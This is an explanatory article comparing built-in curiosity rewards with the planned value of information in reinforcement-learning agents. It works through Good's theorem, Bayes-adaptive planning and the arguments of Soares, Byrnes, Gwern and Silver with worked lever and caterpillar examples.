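# Innate curiosity versus the instrumental value of information in planning agents

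## Curiosity rewards and the value of information

Exploration, in the study of decision-making, means choosing actions at least partly for what they will reveal. A rat sniffing around a new cage is exploring, and so is a shopkeeper who stocks an unproven brand to find out whether it sells. Artificial agents can explore for either of two reasons. Their designers may have given them a curiosity reward, a term that rewards novelty, surprise or learning for its own sake, which makes information what philosophers call a terminal goal. Or the agents may work out that knowing more will help them get something else, which gives information instrumental value. The dispute is whether an agent that plans well enough to recognize this instrumental value still needs a curiosity reward.

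### Planners and their rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A planner, or model-based agent, has a learned model that predicts the results of possible actions, a reward function that assigns a number to those results, and a search procedure that picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, contrast such agents with model-free ones, which learn what to do directly from experience without a model of the world, and note some evidence that model-based agents do better when data are scarce. A discount factor, a number below 1, multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, so an agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards.

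Every reinforcement learner faces some version of the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. For example, an online shop that does not yet know how customers respond to its suggestions can keep displaying whatever looks most profitable now, or display something less promising whose sales figures would improve later choices.

The simplest way to push an agent toward exploring is to change what it collects. In the general form that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the agent's reward at time *t* becomes

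$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \eta_t \, r^{i}_t$$

where $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ is the curiosity reward and $\eta$ is a weight that designers may let shrink over time. The planner maximises the sum, and it has no way of telling which part its designers really cared about. If the weight is large enough it will give up task reward for surprises. The designers of *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, met this problem directly: they pay a model for answers that it finds surprising, but cap the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward, because an uncapped bonus can favour answers that are merely odd.

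Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and begins life with random, useless outputs. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified in advance by the genome and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. Hunger and pain belong to the Steering Subsystem, and so would a curiosity drive, meaning a hardwired curiosity reward. Because the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to the concepts that the Learning Subsystem acquires, an innate reward for "facts that would help with solar cells" is hard to arrange. A reward for some generic signal of novelty looks much easier.

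### What a curiosity reward measures

Engineers have tried many such signals, and most of the argument turns on three. The most familiar is prediction error. The agent's model forecasts the next state of the world, and the agent receives a reward in proportion to how wrong the forecast was:

$$r^{i}_t = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $f(s_t,a_t)$ is the state the model predicts after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one well-known version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, as computing the prediction error within a learned representation of the state that keeps task-relevant information.

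A visit-count bonus dispenses with forecasts and pays for rarity:

$$r^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)+1}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of earlier visits to the state. The first visit earns 1 and the fourth earns a half. Counting works badly where no two observations are ever quite alike, as with camera images. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines a remedy from 2016, the pseudo-count: a predictor assigns a probability to an observation before and after seeing it again, and the size of the change indicates how many times the agent has, in effect, seen it already.

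Information gain is the measure closest to the everyday idea of learning. It compares the agent's prior, the probabilities it gave to possible worlds before an observation, with its posterior, the probabilities it gives them afterwards:

$$r^{i}_t = H(\text{prior}) - H(\text{posterior})$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A single surprising observation can leave an agent less certain than before, making the reduction in entropy negative, but the average reduction over the possible observations, called mutual information, is never negative.

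Information gain, count bonuses and prediction error reward an agent differently for tossing a fair coin. If the agent knows the coin is fair, it learns nothing about the world from a toss, so its information gain is zero. The count bonus shrinks as the agent sees more heads and tails. The prediction-error reward continues at the same rate indefinitely, because no model can predict the next toss. This causes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching static.

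None of these formulas mentions the task. An agent can gain a great deal of information about the number of tiles on a ceiling.

### What a trial is worth

A planner without any curiosity reward can still put a price on finding out. The value of information is the expected gain, in the agent's other goals, from deciding after learning something instead of before:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

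In this formula, $a$ is an action, $o$ is an observation the agent might make, and $U$ is the agent's utility, which measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The left-hand term is the expected value of the best choice after the observation, and the right-hand term is the value of the best choice without it.

A simple example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers. It knows that lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. It has never tried lever B, which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and 0 otherwise. The agent has a uniform prior over that probability, so it expects a reward of 0.5 from B. If only the next pull mattered, it would choose A.

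Suppose it tries B once. With this prior, Bayes' rule gives B an expected payment of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ successes in $n$ pulls. A success raises B's mean to 2/3, and the agent will stay with B. A failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent will go back to A and its 0.6. Each outcome had an even chance, so the expected best choice after the trial is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 \approx 0.633$$

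per pull, where before it was worth 0.6. The trial itself cost 0.1, the difference between the 0.6 the agent gave up and the 0.5 it could expect from B. A gain of 0.033 on each later pull covers that cost if more than three pulls remain. With an endless supply of pulls, the discount factor does the work of the deadline, and the trial pays if the factor is above 0.75.

These figures slightly understate the value of trying B, because they assume that the agent settles on one lever for good after a single pull of B. An agent that also plans to abandon B if a later pull is disappointing can expect 2.433 from four pulls that begin with B, against 2.4 from four pulls of A, so the trial is worthwhile for it even if only three pulls remain afterward. Planning that accounts for the agent's own future learning is called Bayes-adaptive planning.

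If lever A pays 0.9 instead, a single success would still raise B's mean only to 2/3, so one trial can no longer change the agent's choice and is worth nothing by itself. Raising B's mean above 0.9 would take nine successes in a row, which the agent initially gives a one in ten chance. The curiosity rewards stay the same because, unlike the value of information, they depend only on the answer and not on what the agent could do with it. The first pull of B still earns a count bonus of 1 and yields an information gain of about 0.19 nats (the unit of entropy in natural logarithms).

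*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) applies the same idea to everything an agent has seen so far. It defines the value of information as the return that the best possible learner expects from its present position, minus the return it would expect from the same position with only its initial beliefs. By this measure, watching television may give an agent plenty of information that has no value. Searching a wing of a maze and finding no reward has positive value, because it narrows the area left to search. The paper treats prediction error, visit counts and information gain as signals of this value, which help an agent when they correlate with it and mislead the agent when they do not.

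### Good's theorem

Trying lever B meant giving something up. When learning requires no such sacrifice, it never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967 in response to a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 proof and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson to a two-page note by Frank Ramsey, which went unnoticed in a Cambridge archive until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986.

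The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives it in perhaps its most compact form. Write $P(o)$ for the chance of each observation and $EU(a \mid o)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ once the agent has made it. An agent that chooses now gets

$$\max_a \sum_o P(o)\, EU(a \mid o)$$

and an agent that looks first gets

$$\sum_o P(o)\, \max_a EU(a \mid o).$$

An agent that chooses without looking can expect the maximum, over actions, of average value. If it looks first, it can pick the best action for each possible observation, so it expects an average of maxima, which is never smaller. The action that was best without looking is still available after every observation, so the agent can always do at least as well as that action by its own updated estimate. It expects to do strictly better unless the same action would be best whatever it saw.

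The guarantee applies only to expected value. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which a person thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so without further news the person stays in. News that it is not raining raises the expected value of going out to 10. If the weather is in fact windy, this true news leads the person to go out and get 6 instead of 8. But before hearing the news, the person could expect about 9.3 from asking whether it was raining and then deciding, compared with 8 from deciding at once.

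Some agents can rationally refuse free information, if their way of weighing risks is rational. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes beyond what the utilities already reflect. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) apply this to a lottery of 100 tickets, using the square of the probability as the function. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If utility is simply money, the safe option scores 1,000 and the risky one about 990, so the agent prefers the safe option.

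This agent would rather not take a free look at whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If the ticket is among them, the risky option then scores about 1,653 and the agent will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Looking therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which the agent ranks lower before looking. This assumes that the agent will follow its later preferences. If it could commit to the safe option in advance, looking would do no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether cases like this count against risk-weighting or in favour of sometimes avoiding evidence. The exception is narrow for the present dispute, since standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return and a designer would have to build risk-weighting in.

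Other agents pose a more practical problem, because they may react to what an agent knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two rival manufacturers with equal costs. If both choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one can see the other's output before choosing its own, the rival exploits this by producing more, and the better-informed firm cuts back. With costless production and a price equal to 1 minus total output, the better-informed firm's profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16.

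Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that such examples compare two different games. He showed that when both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed cannot end up worse off. The harm therefore seems to come from the rival's knowing that the firm will look, since a firm that looked in secret would lose nothing. Planners that share a world with people or other planners can be harmed in the same way, because the others will often know that they are looking.

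The proof also assumes that learning a fact doesn't change the options. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography can find out beforehand who the villain is. The information is free, but it would spoil the novel.

Pettigrew adds a case that bears more closely on machines with imperfect models. Someone has a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Asked its colour, he says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A listener who takes his answer at face value will give teal a probability of one half either way, and so will accept a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. At the original odds that gamble loses a third of a unit on average, so the listener would do better not to ask. A listener who understood the speaker's habit would know that "teal or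 ochre" meant ochre, and the theorem would hold again. The agent's model has to include how its evidence is produced, and a learned model may leave that out.

### Behaviour, mechanism and end

Good's theorem does not make a planner curious in the ordinary sense. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI could learn without being curious. He thinks people who claim otherwise conflate three things: behaviours that help a mind figure out the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until the mind can explain it; the drive through which evolution produced those behaviours in humans; and the curiosity that people enjoy and value for its own sake. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, Soares argues, but it does not follow that it will have the drive, still less that it will value knowledge for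 its own sake.

The agent with the levers supports his narrow point. It explores by pulling lever B to learn about it, but only because it calculates that the information will help with future pulls. It places no value on knowing B's chance of paying in itself. If it were told that the next pull would be the last, it would take the 0.6 option, even though it would then never learn B's chance of paying.

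A planner with a curiosity reward may well behave like one that values information only as a means, but learning is one of its ends by construction, because learning is part of what it maximises. It is less clear whether learning is an end for an agent that was only trained with a curiosity reward. The reward strengthened certain habits, which might survive as ends, survive as rules of thumb that serve other ends, or fade when the reward stops. The agent's behaviour in ordinary circumstances often won't show which of these happened. A more telling test is to offer the agent information it cannot use and see whether it gives up a little of something else it values in exchange.

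Soares holds the first of three views, that planning is enough because an agent that can work out the value of information will explore as much as its goals require. The second view is that curiosity belongs in the agent as a built-in reward. One reader of Soares's post argues for this view and expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default. The reader grants that a superintelligent agent could plan its way to curious behaviour, but says something has to get it to that point, and a drive that lets it improve its model through free play is a very effective way to do so. The reader also allows that designers could leave the drive out for safety if they made a big enough effort. Byrnes holds the third view, that a curiosity reward is needed only early in training and that designers could probably turn it off later.

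All three camps can accept Good's theorem, which concerns an agent that already has sensible beliefs and can finish its calculations. They disagree about agents that don't meet these conditions. A bounded agent, one with too little computation, memory or model to find the best plan, may be unable to work out what a trial is worth, and a crude bonus might then serve it better than a bad estimate. An agent at the very start of learning has hardly any model to plan with. Experiments can also test whether agents trained only on task reward come to explore anyway, as another of Soares's readers maintains they will wherever exploring increases that reward. People and animals may seek out facts they have no use for, which would be a different kind of evidence. An agent that explores only while it expects to gain from it will at some point stop, perhaps with a false belief that one more pull would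 have corrected.

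## The case that planning is enough

The agent with the two levers tried lever B because it had calculated what the trial would be worth on later pulls. People who think planning is enough believe this calculation extends to everything an agent might want to find out. If an agent can predict how its own beliefs will change, it can treat learning as one more consequence of an action and value it in the same units as the other consequences, so it doesn't need a separate reward for learning.

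### Planning through one's own learning

Theorists describe an ordinary planning problem as a Markov decision process: a set of physical states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and a discount factor. An agent that knew all of these would have nothing to explore. Most agents begin without knowing the probabilities or the rewards, so Bayes-adaptive planning expands the state to include both the physical state $s$ and the history $h$ of everything the agent has done and seen. Because the history determines the agent's posterior, each step updates both the agent's physical state and its state of knowledge. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the approach to dual control, a branch of control theory from the 1960s that can be understood as treating the unknown properties of a system as hidden parts of its state.

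The highest expected return available from any such pair satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a position through the values of the positions that can follow it:

$$V^*(s,h) = \max_a \Big[ \bar{R}(s,h,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,r} P(s', r \mid s, h, a)\; V^*(s', h') \Big]$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the immediate reward the agent expects given its history, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $P$ is the probability the agent currently assigns to seeing state $s'$ and reward $r$ next. The new history $h'$ is the old one with the latest action, reward and state added.

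In a world with a limited number of states, a table of counts can replace the full history. For each state and action, the table records how often each result followed. The predicted probability of a result is its count divided by the total for that state and action. The lever agent's estimate of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ has this form, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to the counts to represent its prior.

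In this equation, unlike in an ordinary planner's, the future value depends on $h'$ rather than $h$. The agent evaluates each possible future with the beliefs it would hold by then. If an observation would lead it to make better choices later, $V^*(s',h')$ already includes the improvement, which therefore counts towards the value of the action that produces the observation. If the observation would change no later choice, the information adds no value. This is why the equation has no bonus term for exploration. The agent chooses all its actions, including any that look exploratory, by maximising a single sum.

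A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning it achieves the highest expected return possible given the prior, after accounting for the reward lost while learning. Its return is still lower, on average, than that of an agent that knew the world from the start. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver accelerates and brakes a few times to test the grip, which slows its first run. It needs no separate reward for learning the friction, because faster later runs make up for the lost time. Exact solutions are typically out of reach except in small problems, as *EUBRL* (2025) notes, and the case for a built-in curiosity reward starts from that difficulty.

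### The caterpillar and the bush

Lidayan and colleagues work through an example small enough to solve exactly. A caterpillar hatches on a weed, where every meal gives a reward of 21. A nearby bush has a one in ten chance of bearing food worth 150 a meal, and otherwise it is bare. The chance is low because butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best plant in the area. Crawling from one plant to the other takes one step and reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5, and it can find out whether the bush has food only by trying to eat there. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward repeated at every step forever is worth twenty times a single one.

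If the caterpillar stays on the weed, it collects $21 \times 20 = 420$. It learns nothing by staying, so if staying is the best choice now, it will be the best choice at every later step.

If it crawls to the bush instead, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.1 it finds food and eats there forever, which is worth $150 \times 20 = 3000$ from the first bite.
- With probability 0.9 it gets nothing, crawls back at a cost of 5 one step later, and eats the weed from the step after that. This is worth $0 - 0.95 \times 5 + 0.95^2 \times 420 \approx 374$.

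The average is about 637. The caterpillar reaches the bush one step from now and pays 5 for the trip, so the whole plan is worth

$$-5 + 0.95 \times 637 \approx 600.$$

The caterpillar should go to the bush. The extra 180 comes entirely from food, with no reward for finding out what is there. Nine caterpillars in ten will find the bush bare and end up about 69 worse off than if they had stayed on the weed, but the tenth gains enough to make the trip worthwhile on average.

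An agent with the same prior can still get this wrong if it plans as though its beliefs would never change. Lidayan and colleagues call such an agent certainty-equivalent. It compares fixed plans. Eating the weed forever is worth 420, moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth 280, and crawling back and forth forever is worth minus 100. So it stays on the weed and never learns what is on the bush. Being able to turn back after seeing a bare bush raises the value of moving there from 280 to 600, but the certainty-equivalent agent leaves this option out of its plans, even though it would in fact turn back.

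With the same figures, the planner adjusts its exploration finely to the chance of food and the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.95, the trip is worthwhile whenever the chance of food is above about 2.8 per cent, whereas the certainty-equivalent agent would move only if the chance were above about 15 per cent. At 0.8, the weed is worth 105 and the trip slightly more than 100, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays put and may miss a much better plant for the rest of its life. Staying is still the right choice given how heavily it discounts the future. A caterpillar that finds the bush bare never checks it again.

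A planner can also rule out many inquiries without solving the whole equation. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) calculates what the agent would gain from learning the exact value of an action, which is an upper limit on what it can gain from one attempt at that action. For the agent with the levers, learning lever B's exact chance of paying would raise the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.68 per pull, compared with 0.633 after a single trial. If lever A pays 0.9, complete knowledge of B would add only 0.005 per pull. Trying B once would then sacrifice 0.4 in expected reward, so even a trial that revealed everything would need 80 later pulls to make up the loss. An agent with fewer pulls left can rule out the trial without further calculation.

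### What a bonus could add

Suppose a designer gives a Bayes-optimal planner a curiosity reward anyway. Lidayan and colleagues proved a theorem about which payments are safe. A payment is certain to leave the best behaviour unchanged, whatever the problem, only if it has the form

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $\phi$ is some score that depends on the history, such as the number of places the agent has visited. A payment of this form works like a loan. The agent receives something when the score rises, but the next step's payment subtracts the score again, and over a whole lifetime the discounted payments add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Any other payment will make the planner explore badly in at least one problem.

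So for an agent that already plans perfectly, a curiosity bonus either has no effect or can do harm. The theorem does not establish how often harm would occur, and a poorly designed bonus might be harmless in every environment the agent meets. Lidayan and colleagues developed the result to help agents that plan imperfectly, and in their experiments bonuses of the safe form speed up learning. They do not conclude that designers should do without bonuses.

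An imperfect agent that needs frequent feedback might also get it from the task itself. In the bush example, the rewards of learning arrive later, one meal at a time, so a learning algorithm has trouble connecting them with the trip. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) addresses this with *predictive reward cashing*, in which an agent that learns something immediately receives the resulting change in its expected future reward. Like a curiosity reward, this signal arrives at the moment of discovery, but its size depends on how much the discovery helps with the task, so a fact that doesn't change expected reward produces no signal.

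### The argument premise by premise

Soares makes his case without equations, starting with survival. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot that understood this would stay out of the way of trucks even if it had no fear of death. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* applies the same reasoning to learning.

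A fuller version is *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The two texts are therefore one position stated twice and not independent support for each other. Put together with the mathematics, the argument has four premises:

1. A capable planner can represent what it doesn't know and predict how an observation would change its beliefs.
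2. If the planner does not want knowledge for its own sake, a fact is worth to it only what the fact adds to the things it does want.
3. The planner can estimate that worth reasonably well, even when it cannot foresee how it would use the fact.
4. The planner acts on its estimates without needing any further motive.

If all four hold, the planner will investigate whatever is worth investigating by its own standards, and a curiosity reward could only push it toward something else.

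Some planners cannot represent their own ignorance. An agent with a single best guess about the world, for example, cannot represent that the bush might be either bare or full. The premise that a planner can represent its ignorance is much easier to accept for a trained system that already knows a lot about the world, including what it tends to be wrong about, than for one that has just started learning.

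The claim about what a fact is worth is close to a definition. Someone who thinks understanding the universe is good in itself may find the life of a planner that values information only instrumentally impoverished, but this objection to what the planner wants gives no reason to expect it to be bad at getting it.

People often fail to act on their estimates. A man may know that a medical check-up is worth an afternoon and still not go. The supplement attributes much of this to human motivation, which works through anticipated pleasure and pain, and observes that other effective systems manage without them. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without anticipating any pleasure in winning. Human curiosity also seems poorly matched to the value of information. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by the anger of Thor, and students today are often bored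 by the mathematical explanation, which is far more useful. A planner that chooses whichever action has the highest estimated value would not neglect an important subject because it was dull.

### Would a planner make itself curious?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a mind without curiosity would not need to acquire it if it already calculated the value of information, because that calculation would lead it to investigate. The book is answering the objection that such a mind would notice the lack and correct it, since a mind that never investigates anything will miss things it needs. It says this objection offers a false choice between enjoying discovery and having no interest in it at all. It compares a pill that would make the mind enjoy investigation to one that would make people love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to get to the shops,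 and loving it would not improve their shopping and could easily get in the way.

The supplement adds an argument about an AI that wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. The AI might correctly predict that, if it rebuilt itself to enjoy discovery, it would be glad afterwards and would not want to change back. But it would also predict that the new version would spend some resources on enjoyment, leaving fewer for cubes. Since it judges the change by its present goal, it refuses.

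This is persuasive for an agent whose calculations are already good. An agent with limited time might reasonably want a simpler rule, as a busy scientist might set aside an hour a week to read outside her field without estimating the value of each article. The supplement allows for this by describing an AI that pokes at its surroundings at random, looks into small anomalies and schedules time for topics that seem unimportant, because experience has shown that the habit is useful. The agent can drop this policy if it stops being useful, which it could not do with a built-in reward.

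The supplement also suggests that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. The story of the titanium cubes supports the opposite conclusion. An agent that values learning for its own sake would foresee that, after the replacement, it would learn only what was useful. That would be a loss by its present goals, so it would have a reason to keep the drive. The supplement partly concedes this in a footnote, which limits the expected pressure toward efficiency to agents that do not otherwise prefer an emotional way of doing things. The argument that planners will not acquire curiosity is therefore stronger than the argument that curious agents will shed it, and a designer who installs the drive cannot count on it disappearing once the agent can plan.

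The supplement describes a pure calculation of the value of information as the most likely outcome for a superintelligence produced by training, but not a certain one. Language models might come to value some useful strategies as ends in themselves, and an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate.

### Curiosity as something an agent learns

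The others who hold this view put less weight on explicit planning and expect training on an ordinary reward to produce curious behaviour wherever it is useful. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of its examples is an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent better tools or found a company.

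In Silver and colleagues' account, an agent has to learn because it cannot know in advance everything it might need. An early human could be born in the Arctic and need to know about polar bears and ice, or in Africa and need to know about lions and mud. All this knowledge is far too much for one brain to hold, so a successful agent has to learn what its own life requires. Silver and colleagues also describe perception as a kind of action. An agent may strike a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks, or turn its head to check for predators, which takes energy and time. An agent that maximises reward would look when the risk of a predator justified the effort.

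Silver and colleagues offer weaker support for planners without curiosity than their title suggests. They devote no section to exploration, as they do to other abilities, and they don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. In a footnote, they allow that the reward an agent learns from may differ from the designer's goal, provided it serves that goal. They also suggest that animals may develop by maximising an internal reward that serves evolutionary fitness. A curiosity drive could be such a reward, so their hypothesis may explain why curiosity exists while leaving open whether an agent needs it built in. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects more broadly that the hypothesis is so vague that it is nearly meaningless, and that its defenders repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The second charge is a little harsh, since Silver and colleagues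 point to programs that mastered Go, chess and Atari games. But none of these examples isolates exploration, and experiments that do are a better guide.

Gwern Branwen, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, is more specific about when curiosity should appear. Gwern, an independent writer who posted the same argument under Soares's essay, treats curiosity as a learned capability that emerges only if it increases reward, and lists what it requires:

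- The environment must contain novelty that neither evolution nor earlier training could have prepared the agent for, but not so much that nothing the agent learns remains useful.
- The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward. Plants cannot, and are never curious.
- It must live long enough to recover the cost of learning, which fits the greater curiosity of the young.
- It must have a memory.

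Gwern argues that curiosity does not emerge if any of these requirements is missing. The list closely matches the conditions under which information has positive value in a Bayes-adaptive problem. For example, the caterpillar, with its low discount factor, effectively fails the lifespan requirement.

Gwern then argues that artificial agents can often escape the conditions that make animals curious. A kitten has to play because there is no way to copy a grown cat's skills into its brain. A robot cat could start with the trained network of every earlier robot cat and adapt to its new body within seconds or minutes, and a large fleet could pool its experience. Recordings of people, including their mistakes and stunts, might contain much of the exploration a machine would otherwise have to do itself, and simulations might supply more. Even a crude rule that makes an agent act at random some of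 the time works surprisingly well when many machines share the results.

Sharing results mainly changes which machines have to explore, rather than whether any do. In the lever example, one trial of lever B gives up 0.1 in expected reward and adds about 0.033 to each later pull. If a thousand machines share the result and each then pulls once, the trial adds about 33 in total. A fleet that pools its results therefore has far more reason than a lone agent to make the first trial, and much less reason to have every machine repeat it.

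In one of Gwern's proposals, a fleet of machines explores efficiently although no individual machine is curious. Under posterior sampling, each machine draws a possible world at random, in proportion to the fleet's current beliefs, and acts as if that world were the real one. Most of the sampled worlds will be wrong, and some machines may be destroyed, but the fleet updates its beliefs from all the results and sends out new machines. Gwern adds that an agent trained to act Bayes-optimally may look curious to a casual observer although it places "zero intrinsic value on information". Such an agent would decline to investigate in some cases where the observer expected it to.

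Silver and colleagues disagree on one point, because they doubt that recorded data can replace an agent's own exploration, except for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. The disagreement affects how far curiosity can become unnecessary. Many agents will hardly need to explore if existing data are enough, but if an agent must do things that nobody has recorded, somebody has to judge which experiments are worth trying, and the case for planning again depends on how well the planner can estimate the value of information.

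### Knowledge with no foreseeable use

The weakest of the four premises is that a planner can estimate the value of a fact whose use it cannot foresee. The usual formula for the value of information needs a list of possible answers and what the agent would do after each, but much valuable knowledge came without such a list. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a person who notices an oddly coloured patch of dirt, has no reason to think it important, digs anyway out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. A planner that needed a reason to dig would apparently have walked past.

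The supplement's reply is that people find the example plausible only because they already sense that some kinds of oddity are worth investigating. Evolution gave them that sense by preserving what had worked. A planner could study past cases of successful curiosity, form the concept of "information that is later valuable for non-obvious reasons", and estimate how often each kind of inquiry yields such information. Using these estimates, it might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging is easy. It could make these decisions without foreseeing what it would find.

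Suppose the agent's records show that 3 out of 200 similar patches of ground hid something that gave a reward of 100. A dig therefore yields 1.5 on average. The agent should dig if the effort reduces its reward by 1, but not if frozen ground raises that reduction to 2. As it records more cases, it can sort them into narrower groups and notice, for example, that patches near old walls yield more.

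This answers the example of the dirt, but the records cover only the kinds of thing that the agent, or someone it can learn from, has already investigated. For a new kind of oddity, the agent must use an estimate from a broader class. Bayes-adaptive planning helps because the first dig into a new kind of patch also shows whether later patches of that kind deserve attention, and the planner includes this information in the dig's value. Much still depends on the prior, since a planner that begins almost certain that unfamiliar oddities don't matter may never collect the evidence that would correct that belief.

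Delay causes another difficulty, because the agent may use a fact only years after learning it and must then recognise that the fact contributed to its success. If it doesn't, its records will understate the value of background knowledge and overstate the value of answers with quick results. Discounting has a similar effect even when the records are perfect. With a discount factor of 0.95, a fact that will yield a reward of 100 in fifty steps is worth less than 8 today. A planner that discounts this heavily would therefore neglect basic research however well it predicted the results, whereas a curiosity reward would come as soon as the agent made the discovery.

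A patient planner with a large future is in a much better position. In the supplement's example, a superintelligence wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies at its disposal. It might use one galaxy and a million years to try every plausible recipe, then use the remaining galaxies to make the best cheesecake it found. During the search, it could also investigate every technology with the slightest chance of being useful. Because one galaxy is only a billionth of its resources, it can look into a great many things whose use it cannot foresee, and its lack of innate curiosity hardly matters until the search is over.

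Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) come closer to a formal test in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*. They compare two ways of exploring an environment over many episodes. Active inference, an approach from neuroscience, scores an action by its expected reward plus the information it should yield. Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, raises each action's estimated value by a margin for how far that estimate might be too low. Neither method solves the full Bayes-adaptive equation, but the comparison separates valuing information itself from valuing what it implies for the current goal. The paper measures regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start.

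When the goal stays the same, valuing information for its own sake brings no advantage. The information an agent can expect from one more visit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visits, while the likely error in its estimate of an action's value shrinks only with the square root of that number. After 100 visits, the information bonus has fallen to about a hundredth of its original size, but the likely error only to a tenth. An agent that explores by information gain can therefore stop exploring too soon and settle permanently on a worse action. Kandemir and Çelikok correct this by taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it suitably, but the resulting guarantee is still no better than the one for Bayes-UCBVI.

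The result changes when an opponent can see the agent's data before choosing the next goal. Bayes-UCBVI focuses on estimating the values that mattered for earlier goals, so the opponent can pick a goal for which its estimates are poor. In the worst case, Bayes-UCBVI's regret after $K$ episodes grows at least as fast as $K/\ln K$, while the repaired information-seeking agent's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. Ignoring constants, after a million episodes these are about 72,000 and 1,000. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that the same thing can happen to an agent that sets its own goals based on what it has seen.

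This mathematical version of the problem of unforeseen uses counts against planners that value information only by their current goal, but less against planning in general. The repaired agent is protected by a margin of error that holds for every possible goal at once, and Kandemir and Çelikok note that an older statistical method that doesn't involve information gain supplies a similar margin. A standard algorithm that explores by visit counts suffers no extra loss when goals change on a schedule fixed in advance, so variety in goals does not by itself cause the problem.

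A planner that expects its goals to change can also include possible future goals in its prior. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves, using the same average of maxima as Good's theorem, that an agent uncertain about its reward function never loses in expectation by learning which one is correct. By the same reasoning, facts that would serve many possible goals have positive value now. But the planner would have to understand how its future goals will depend on what it finds. If it treated new goals as random draws when they actually depended on its own blind spots, it would still undervalue the information it was missing.

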